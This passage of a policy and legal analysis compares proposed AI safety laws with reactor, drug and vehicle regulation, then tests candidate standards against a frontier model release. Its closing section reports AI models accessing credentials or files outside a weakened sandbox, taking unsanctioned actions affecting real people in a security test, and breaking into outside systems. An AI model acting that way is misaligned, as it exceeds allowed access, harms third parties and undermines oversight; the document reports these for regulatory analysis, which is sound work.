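
The Code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign it must show that they comply with the Act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The Commission can investigate a model and order a company to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, far more than California could collect for a single violation.

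### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead a group of three sponsors from each party. The bill copies California's thresholds for catastrophic risk almost word for word. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

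- gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere. It also leaves out harm that builds up over many small incidents, however large the total.

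Larger developers have more duties, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a framework; hire an outside auditor each year to check compliance; register with the government |
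| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If better training methods made a cheaper model equally dangerous, the law could not cover it until Congress acted.

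The Under Secretary would also write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, each framework must conform to them. The bill's section requiring a framework lists what the framework must contain but does not mention those minimum requirements, so the sponsors should add a cross-reference.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

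The bill's main safety standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This means mitigation "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of each. Of the texts discussed here, the bill comes closest to the way the FDA judges drugs.

The resemblance is limited. Unlike drug law, the FRONTIER Act counts "anticipated" benefits and does not specify what evidence must support them. The benefits and risks would also often fall on different people, because most victims of an AI-assisted epidemic would have benefited little or not at all from the model that contributed to it.

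A hypothetical model shows how much risk the test could allow. Suppose that each year the model brings its users $10 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year. If a verifier valued each life at $10 million, the expected harm would be $100 million, or 1 percent of the benefits, and the model would pass easily. A verifier who gave extra weight to disasters might reject it. The bill requires that probability and magnitude be considered but does not specify how to combine them.

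The test also does not account for how easily a company could reduce the risk. Suppose a $1 million filter would halve the chance of the attack and save an expected five lives a year. The definition does not require the filter, because the benefits outweigh the risk even without it. Under an "unreasonable risk" test, leaving the filter out would be strong evidence against the company, because a risk is less reasonable when it is easy to avoid. Requiring developers to take any precaution whose benefit clearly exceeds its cost would fix this, much as the NRC's backfit rule does for reactors.

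### When a verifier finds a weakness

Companies called independent verification organizations would judge adequacy. The Under Secretary would license each one after finding it independent of the AI industry and its methods good enough. A very large developer would choose a verifier and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier would report at least every six months and would cover models the developer used only internally.

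If a report identified a weakness, the verifier would recommend a correction and the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do. The verifier would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company would have to send the opinion to the Under Secretary and publish the report with redactions.

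The bill does not expressly require the company to follow the recommendation. It imposes fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to retain a verifier, give it access, respond to it or publish its reports, but not for having inadequate safeguards. A company could reply on time that it disagreed, publish the criticism and keep selling the model. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close this gap. But that requirement appears in a list of rules for licensing and overseeing verifiers, so a company could argue that it gives the Under Secretary no power over developers.

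Verifiers would have some reason to be strict. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license if models it has verified fail to reach acceptable mitigation, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company did not carry out. But people harmed in a catastrophe could hold a licensed verifier liable only for death or serious physical injury, and only by proving willful misconduct, not just carelessness, with clear and convincing evidence.

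All of this depends on an office that the bill barely establishes. The bill creates the post of Under Secretary in its list of definitions, and the only fees it provides for would cover the cost of registering developers. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* discusses this weakness.

### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

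The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. It would generally last no more than 45 days. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order would require a written finding and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

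The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is only a possibility of harm, so one could be "present" today even if the disaster were years away. Read literally, the definition would let the Secretary suspend almost any model with a foreseeable and material chance of causing a catastrophe. The sponsors probably meant something narrower, because they called this an emergency power and made the orders short-lived. A court might interpret "imminent" accordingly, but the sponsors could remove the ambiguity by requiring that the harm itself be imminent.

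The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Rep. Lori Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause would displace a law already in force, such as SB 53.

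### Revisions and other proposals in Congress

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

On November 19 Trahan released revisions that would add corrective orders and make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. Both changes address weaknesses in the July text. If the government could order a company to correct inadequate safeguards before danger became imminent, a verifier's criticism could have legal consequences. California could keep SB 53 or pass a stricter law. Developers would lose the single national rulebook that the July text offered, so some may withdraw their support.

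The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a separate bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline has no operative wording, so nobody can yet tell what the bill would require a developer to prove.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products "with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks", according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relayed reporting by Reuters. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were still discussing how much power the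 government should have and who should run the safety tests, and had published no text by mid-September.

These descriptions could fit very different laws. A duty to design with a goal could require only sincere effort, which would be weaker than SB 1047's reasonable care. A power to block "unsafe" models could resemble reactor licensing if the government had to approve every release, or the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders if it could act only against an urgent danger.

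A coalition of advocacy groups has pressed the senators to be more definite. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), it called for the government to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards," require independent audits, and create a federal floor that would preserve stronger state laws. The coalition did not propose a level of safety. That leaves the hardest part of the drafting to Congress or an agency, as Congress left the NRC to define "adequate protection."

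### Voluntary testing and the unpublished framework

The executive branch has moved faster than Congress. In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which relies on voluntary cooperation, including government testing of advanced models before release. It also directs agencies to set up a clearinghouse to find, confirm and patch software flaws with willing AI developers, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

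The administration then drew up a framework for advanced models but had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. Nobody outside a limited group knew which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

A voluntary test can work like a license if companies believe that skipping it would hurt them. The federal government buys AI services, controls exports and can hurt a company in many other ways, so a developer might delay a release until officials were satisfied, even though no statute required it to. The NRC's "adequate protection" standard is vague too, but Congress enacted it openly, and the NRC publishes detailed rules and must defend its decisions in court. If officials informally discourage a release under an unpublished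 framework, the company can't know what would satisfy them. If the model is later released, the public can't tell what tests it passed.

"License" is too strong a word, because a company can legally refuse a voluntary test. The government also has good reasons to keep some tests secret. A published list of questions about making pathogens would help terrorists and would let developers train their models to pass. But the government can publish a standard without publishing the test. The NRC's public regulations describe the general kind of attack a nuclear plant must withstand, while the agency keeps the details confidential.

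The FRONTIER Act could limit this informal system. Its clause on exclusive powers covers any federal action with the "purpose or effect" of restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If officials used a voluntary test to hold up a release on that ground, the developer could ask a court to stop them.

### Four types of standard

The texts contain four types of standard, which differ mainly in what would put a developer in the wrong:

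- Disclose. The developer breaks the law by hiding its plans, misdescribing them or failing to follow them. It decides for itself how much risk to accept.
- Mitigate adequately. The developer must reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and someone has to judge whether it has done enough.
- Avoid unreasonable risk. The developer must not release a model that poses such a risk, and a court usually decides after the fact whether it did.
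- Stop imminent danger. The developer may go ahead until the government finds an urgent threat and orders it to stop.

| Text | Type | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Avoid unreasonable risk | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Disclose | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text | Avoid unreasonable risk | Replaced by amendments before taking effect |
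| New York RAISE Act, amended | Disclose | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclose | Enacted |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Mitigate adequately | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Disclose; mitigate adequately; stop imminent danger | Pending in the House |
| SAFE AI Act | Not yet clear | Outline published in November 2026 |
| Senate proposal | Duty of care, possibly with a limit on risk; power to block releases | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |
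| Executive Order 14409 | No published standard | In effect; testing is voluntary |

The FRONTIER Act's adequacy standard is the hardest to classify. It describes a level of mitigation, as the European rules do, but the July text sets no penalty for falling short of it. Until a danger became imminent, a very large developer would in practice face a disclosure rule supplemented by an expert's opinion. The European rules also leave the initial judgment to the developer, but the Commission can order the developer to do more.

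## How the standards differ on threshold, proof, cost and court review

Reactor law has two standards, one for granting a license and another for changing a licensed plant. The table compares them with drug approval and the vehicle test on the five questions every safety standard must settle. The last row shows what happens while the agency does nothing.

| Question | Reactor license | Backfit | Drug approval | Vehicle test |
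|---|---|---|---|---|
| How safe? | Adequate protection, an absolute level short of zero risk | Adequate protection; beyond that, a substantial increase in protection | Benefits outweigh risks for the labeled use | A printed limit, such as 60 g on a dummy's chest |
| Who must prove it? | The applicant | NRC staff | The company | The manufacturer certifies; NHTSA must show a violation |
| By what evidence? | The technical information the NRC deems necessary | A written analysis, or a documented reason for an exception | Adequate and well-controlled investigations of effectiveness; all reasonably applicable tests of safety | Instrument readings from a set procedure |
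| May cost count? | No | Only beyond adequate protection | Price does not count; harm to patients does | Yes, when NHTSA writes the standard |
| What if the product falls short? | The NRC denies or revokes the license | The owner must make the change | The FDA refuses or withdraws approval | Recall and possible penalties |
| What if the agency does nothing? | The reactor stays idle | The plant runs as before | The drug stays off the market | The car stays on sale |

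### Vague standards and gatekeepers

Deciding whether a reactor provides adequate protection, or whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, takes judgment as well as measurement. Congress gave those decisions to agencies with expert staff and made developers wait for the agencies' approval. Once NHTSA has set a numerical limit such as 60 g, manufacturers can apply it themselves because it doesn't require that kind of judgment.

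The pairings would work badly if reversed. If reactor companies certified their own plants as adequately safe, each would choose its own level of safety, and the NRC could only offer a different opinion. If the FDA only checked readings against written limits, it would have little use for most of its doctors and statisticians. But a regulator can combine expert judgment with written tests. Under the newer reactor license, NRC experts judge safety before construction and write down the tests that the finished plant must pass.

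### When the agency does nothing

The backfit standard is closer to the vehicle standard than to the reactor licensing standard. Once the NRC has issued a license, its staff must prove that any change is justified, and the plant keeps running in the meantime. Drugs are similar in that an approved drug stays on the market until the company or the government acts. A regulator therefore has the most power just before it approves a product, and a product that changes often afterward can escape much of the scrutiny applied before approval.

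When budget cuts reduce the number of reviewers at the NRC or the FDA, new reactors and drugs arrive later. Cuts to NHTSA's inspectors don't delay new cars, but they leave defective ones on the road longer.

### Where cost comes in

NHTSA weighs cost when it writes a standard, the FDA counts harm to patients but not price, and the NRC must ignore cost until protection is adequate. When a health statute does not mention cost, courts may conclude that the agency cannot consider it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), on federal limits for ozone and fine particles in the air. The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". Industry groups argued that a very expensive limit could harm health by closing factories and impoverishing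 their workers. The Court agreed that this could happen, but found that Congress had known this and addressed cost in other parts of the Act. It would not infer a power to weigh cost from words as modest as "adequate margin". The D.C. Circuit had used similar reasoning about reactors in 1987.

A difference of one word in a statute can change whether an agency must consider cost. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the statute let the EPA regulate toxic emissions from power plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The Supreme Court held that the EPA could not find regulation appropriate without considering its cost.

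A ban on considering cost is also hard to enforce. The industry groups in *Whitman* suspected that the EPA was secretly weighing cost, and the Court answered that proof of this would be a reason to strike down the limits. But this would be hard to prove, because an agency that thinks a safeguard is too expensive can conclude that protection is adequate without it. The NRC at least publishes the trade-off in its cost-benefit analyses for backfits.

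### How much Congress may leave open

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing that power to an agency. Congress may let an agency fill in details if the statute gives it an "intelligible principle" to follow. A company can therefore challenge a vague safety standard by arguing that Congress never decided how much safety to require.

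Reactor law shows how much courts will tolerate from regulators. In 1966 a Florida utility applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, asked the Atomic Energy Commission to consider whether the plant could survive a bombing attack from Cuba. The commission refused and wrote a rule that applicants need not design against enemy attack. It reasoned that civilian companies could not predict such attacks, that defense was the military's job, and that secret information should not be discussed in public hearings.

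The D.C. Circuit upheld that choice in *Paul Siegel v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1968). It described the Atomic Energy Act as "virtually unique" in how much responsibility it gave the agency and how little it prescribed. Congress had followed President Eisenhower's advice not to anticipate all the new industry's problems by law. An applicant had to guard against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against a foreign air force. The commission could thus decide which dangers counted, as well as how much protection was enough.

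*Whitman* confirmed that a statute need not contain a number. A lower court had faulted the EPA for not explaining "how much is too much". That is hard to answer for ozone and particles because both can do some harm at any concentration above zero. The Supreme Court replied that it had never required Congress to supply such a figure. It had found an intelligible principle missing in only two statutes, both in 1935. One gave the president no guidance on when to ban certain shipments of oil, and the other let him approve codes of "fair competition" for the whole economy.

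*Whitman* also held that if a statute gives an agency unlimited power, the agency cannot save it by adopting a narrower reading, because choosing the limits would itself be legislation. Detailed regulations therefore cannot save a statute that does not itself contain a guiding principle.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a numerical limit would be any better than a qualitative standard. The case concerned a fund that subsidizes communications for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telephone companies pay into the fund, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets their contributions at whatever is "sufficient" for the programs. For the first quarter of 2022, the FCC proposed 25.2 percent of the relevant revenue. The challengers wanted Congress to set a rate or a cap.

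The majority pointed out that a cap of $5 trillion would satisfy the challengers but limit nothing. The ordinary word "sufficient" could limit more because it sets both a minimum and a maximum. A friend who is asked to order enough food for five people and has 500 pizzas delivered has not followed instructions. The rest of the statute named the people the fund should help and the kinds of service it could support.

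The ruling matters for drafting in two ways. First, if a word like "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum, an agency told only to secure "adequate" safety might be unable to demand more. The NRC can do so because a separate section of the Atomic Energy Act authorizes it. Second, Congress must give an agency more guidance when it grants broader power, and more still when the agency's rules affect the whole economy. A law that told an agency to make all AI "safe" would therefore be easier to challenge in court than one limited to listed catastrophic harms. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment expects lower courts to develop this guidance requirement, along with the ruling's attention to statutory context.

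### The benzene ruling

Even a constitutional statute can require an agency to show that a problem is serious before it acts. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia, but most of the evidence came from much higher exposures. OSHA assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe, so it chose the lowest level it considered feasible.

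The Supreme Court rejected OSHA's benzene rule in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. No opinion had a majority, but four justices read "safe" in OSHA's statute to mean free of significant risk, not free of all risk. Under their reading, OSHA first had to show that workers probably faced a significant risk at the existing limit and that a lower limit would reduce it. They wrote that a 1 in a billion chance of dying of cancer from chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, while a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from gasoline vapor might well be.

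OSHA has since used a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a 45-year working life as a benchmark. The NRC's safety goal for cancer near a reactor is 2 in a million a year, or about 1 in 11,000 over the same period. OSHA's benchmark is therefore about 11 times the NRC's goal. The comparison is imperfect because workers, unlike a reactor's neighbors, are paid for the work that exposes them to the risk.

Justice Marshall, dissenting with three others, objected that the ruling made workers bear the danger whenever science was uncertain. The four-justice plurality had tried to address this concern by letting OSHA rely on cautious assumptions that reputable scientific thought supported. OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987, this time with estimates of the risk, so the demand for proof delayed the limit by nine years but did not change it.

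The ruling interprets OSHA's statute and does not automatically apply to other statutes. It also matters less in licensing, where the applicant bears the burden of proof. But it would seriously hinder an agency that had to write rules to prevent a kind of disaster that has never happened. Congress could avoid the problem by stating what the agency must show, such as a credible path to mass casualties.

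### How judges review a safety decision

If an agency has acted within its statute, courts then ask whether its decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious". In June 1983, the Supreme Court reached different answers to that question in two rulings less than three weeks apart.

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, the Supreme Court reviewed an NRC rule telling licensing boards to assume, when they studied a plant's environmental effects, that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radioactivity. This was uncertain because no permanent repository existed. The Court upheld the assumption without dissent. The NRC had acknowledged the uncertainty, and it had overstated other releases from the fuel cycle, which left some margin for error. The justices added that courts should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of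 science". The United States still has no permanent repository for its power plants' spent fuel, so the prediction remains untested.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) lost *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. In 1977 the Department of Transportation had ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts, which it estimated would save about 12,000 lives a year. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of cars, but most of these belts could be permanently detached. NHTSA, under new leadership, decided that too many people would detach them and repealed the requirement.

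All nine justices found the repeal arbitrary because NHTSA had not considered requiring airbags alone, the obvious alternative if belts were the problem. Five justices also faulted NHTSA's reasoning about belts. An automatic belt stays fastened unless someone detaches it, so the same laziness that keeps people from buckling ordinary belts would keep them from detaching automatic ones. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the other four, thought NHTSA had explained its reasoning about belts well enough. He considered a change of administration a perfectly reasonable basis for reappraising a program's costs and benefits, within the limits Congress has set.

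Judges therefore give an agency great freedom on the science but expect it to explain its choice and address obvious alternatives. They expect the same when an agency weakens a rule. If the NRC completes its plan to drop the duty to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", its explanation will have to meet the standard set in *State Farm*. Courts do much less about an agency that never writes a rule. They can order it to end an unreasonable delay, but they are reluctant to tell it which problems to tackle first.

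### "Adequate" and "unreasonable" after *Loper Bright*

From 1984 to 2024, courts applied the *Chevron* doctrine. If a statute was ambiguous, judges accepted any reasonable reading by the agency that administered it, even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive.

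The change is smaller for "adequate" than it first appears, because the Court recognized that the best reading of a statute may be that Congress left a decision to the agency. It cited flexible words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" as signs of this. One of its examples was a nuclear law that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations" of the NRC. In such cases a court determines the limits of the agency's power and checks that the agency has reasoned properly within them.

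A court would decide for itself whether adequate protection lets the NRC consider a company's finances, because that is a question about what the statute means. It would still defer to the NRC, under *Baltimore Gas*, on whether a particular cooling system is reliable enough. Most disputes about how safe a reactor must be fall between these two examples. The NRC has a good argument that it should decide them, because the Act repeatedly refers to what the commission "may deem necessary".

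"Unreasonable risk" depends more on who enforces it. NHTSA applies the phrase when it writes vehicle standards under powers Congress gave it. Under California's vetoed SB 1047, a court would have applied the phrase with no agency rule to defer to, so *Loper Bright* would hardly have mattered.

Courts can also use their new independence from agencies' interpretations to uphold a broad statute by reading it narrowly. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research*, Justice Kagan cited *Loper Bright* when she read the FCC's powers as limited.

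The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) argues that *Loper Bright* offers some protection against political pressure. Under *Chevron*, each president could push an agency toward a different permissible reading of its statute, whereas now everyone is bound by the best reading. But this offers the least protection when the standard is vague. If the best reading of "adequate protection" is that the commissioners decide how much is enough, a court will mostly leave that decision to them.

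### The president's power to remove commissioners

Congress created the NRC in 1974 to separate safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power. The president could remove a commissioner only for cause, which *Murray, Whitehouse, Heinrich Statement on Trump Firing NRC Commissioner Hanson* described as limited grounds, including inefficiency. The statement came after President Trump removed Christopher Hanson, a former chair, in June 2025. Hanson said the president had acted without cause and contrary to law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025). He did not challenge his removal, according to Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026), so no court ruled on it.

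A year later, a case about another agency largely settled the issue. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) because her service did not fit his priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect FTC commissioners from removal, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protection. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and the majority regarded all of this as executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president.

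The Regulatory Review concluded that the NRC is now under direct presidential control, with "no exceptions for nuclear safety". That goes further than the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which expressly did not address officials who were not before the Court. But the NRC also writes binding rules and decides cases, so the Court's reasoning very probably covers it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) is more cautious and describes similar removal protections at dozens of agencies as "on precarious legal footing".

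The Federal Reserve is the main exception so far. On the same day, the Court ruled against the president's attempt to fire one of its governors. The Congressional Research Service says the decision upheld the governors' protection because of the central bank's distinct history, while the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* calls it a narrow ruling about the governor's right to argue her case. Neither reading gives much support for protecting the members of an agency founded in 1974.

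The majority in *Slaughter* argued that the president's power to remove agency leaders makes government accountable, because voters know whom to blame. It added that an agency shielded from the president is still subject to politics and often becomes more obedient to Congress. The Regulatory Review replied that an overstretched regulator has lost some of its ability to resist pressure for fast approvals and that nuclear accidents are now more likely, but it did not estimate by how much. The president could always remove the leaders of the FDA and NHTSA, so independence is not essential to safety regulation. But NHTSA applies published limits and the FDA applies a statutory test of evidence, while "adequate protection" gives a nuclear commissioner less specific grounds for resisting pressure.

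Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but asked whether Congress would have given these agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. If more justices share his concern, the Court could tighten the nondelegation doctrine, and vague safety standards would be an obvious target.

Congress still has some ways to limit a president's influence over a commission. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members before a commission can act, or more than a bare majority of votes. If a five-member commission had three members from the president's party and needed four votes, it could not act without a vote from outside that party. Firing the other two members would not help the president, because the remaining three could not act. Such a rule would protect the public when a commission must approve a product before anyone can use it, since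 deadlock would keep the product off the market. Where companies certify their own products, deadlock would block new safety rules and leave the products on sale.

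## Candidate standards for frontier AI, tried on one model release

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the most capable AI models in the world, on November 9, 2026. No US agency had to approve it. Suppose Congress had already created an AI agency and given it one of the standards used for reactors, drugs or vehicles, or a ban on unreasonable risk. The agency or a court would then have had to apply one of these clauses to the evidence available that week.

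| Model for the clause | Clause | What the developer would file |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors | No one may release a frontier model until the agency finds reasonable assurance that the model and its safeguards provide adequate protection against catastrophic harm. | Its analysis of the dangers, test results, and plans for safeguards, security and monitoring |
| Drugs: proof | No one may release a frontier model capable of aiding a catastrophe unless adequate and well-controlled investigations show that its safeguards prevent that use. | Full reports of controlled trials of the safeguards |
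| Drugs: weighing | The agency must refuse a release unless the model's demonstrated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks for the uses and users named in the application. | Evidence of benefits, an estimate of the risks, and a list of uses and users |
| Vehicles | A developer may release a frontier model once it certifies that the model takes a forbidden action in no more than 1 percent of runs of each test the agency has published. | A certificate, with test records on request |
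| Unreasonable risk | No one may release a frontier model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. | Nothing in advance, unless a rule also requires a safety case |

### What was known at release

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organizations generally have to apply for access.

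Anthropic published its test results in a system card, a technical report on the model. In the biology tests, participants used the model for two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the card describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating how new an idea is. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. The company decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but wanted to know what result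 would have triggered it.

The evidence on hacking is less reassuring. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the model rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September, found 81.3 percent with its safeguards off. These results rule out the argument that Mythos 5.2 was too weak to help an attacker. Fable relies on classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, while Mythos relies more on Anthropic's vetting of customers.

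Anthropic tested the model for unsafe autonomous behavior in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment). The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had asked Mythos 5, with internet access enabled, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as low for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed.

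### A finding of adequate protection

Under the reactor clause, the agency could ask for almost anything, including rerunning Anthropic's tests, hiring people to attack the safeguards and inspecting the company's security. Outsiders now have much less access. For example, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assessed how transparent and verifiable the documentation was, but did not test the models.

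The agency would have difficulty deciding what counts as adequate. Nobody has written rules for AI as detailed as the NRC's rules for reactors, so the agency would be in roughly the same position as the Atomic Energy Commission when it reviewed Fermi 1 in 1956.

The agency would probably compare the new model with models already in use. On that basis Fable 5.2 would get its license, because it was only modestly better than its predecessors at biology and misbehaved about as often as Opus 5.5 in the sandbox. The agency would probably allow Mythos too, but its jump in hacking ability was larger, so Anthropic would have to keep vetting its customers.

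Comparing each model to the last lets small increases in risk compound. If every release raised the risk by 10 percent and the agency approved each one because the increase was small, the risk would more than double after eight releases (1.1⁸ = 2.14). Mowshowitz has a similar worry about the biology tests and doubts that they would give warning of a sudden change in what models can do.

A numerical limit would prevent this drift, and several researchers have proposed one. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguished risk thresholds, which limit how likely a given level of harm may be, from capability thresholds, which specify what a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards. They recommended using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable to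 base release decisions on directly.

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a highly advanced AI system. He followed the example of Arthur Compton, who later recalled going ahead with the first atomic bomb test after the estimated chance of igniting the atmosphere was slightly below three in a million. Compton's colleagues could calculate that chance from known physics, but nobody has an equivalent theory of when an AI model will misbehave, so an AI developer would need to rely much more on testing.

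### The rule of three

Testing can support a numerical limit only if the developer runs enough tests. If a model fails at a rate *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5 percent when *n* is 3 ÷ *p*. A developer that sees no failures in *n* trials can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

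If Mythos 5.2 had taken no unsanctioned actions in AISI's 43 runs, the result would have shown only that its failure rate in that test was below about 7 percent (3 ÷ 43). To show a rate below one in a million, Anthropic would need 3 million trials without a failure.

Running a computer-only test 3 million times may be feasible. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens (short pieces of text). If each run used 200,000 output tokens, it would cost $8, and 3 million runs would cost $24 million, less than many drug trials. This excludes the cost of input and of building 3 million scenarios that differ enough to count as independent. A test with human participants, such as novices in a laboratory, could not be run 3 million times.

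The trials must also resemble the situations in which the model could do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests that it thought might have had internet access, and found three incidents. After finding a fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious.

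The first search gives a rate of about 1 in 47,000, and the second about 1 in 120 million. Both calculations are correct, but most of the transcripts in the second search gave Claude little or no opportunity to break into anything. A company that could choose its own denominator could make its model look more than 2,000 times safer. If Congress or the agency wanted a numerical limit, it would have to specify what counts as a trial and what counts as a failure.

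### Drug-style proof that safeguards work

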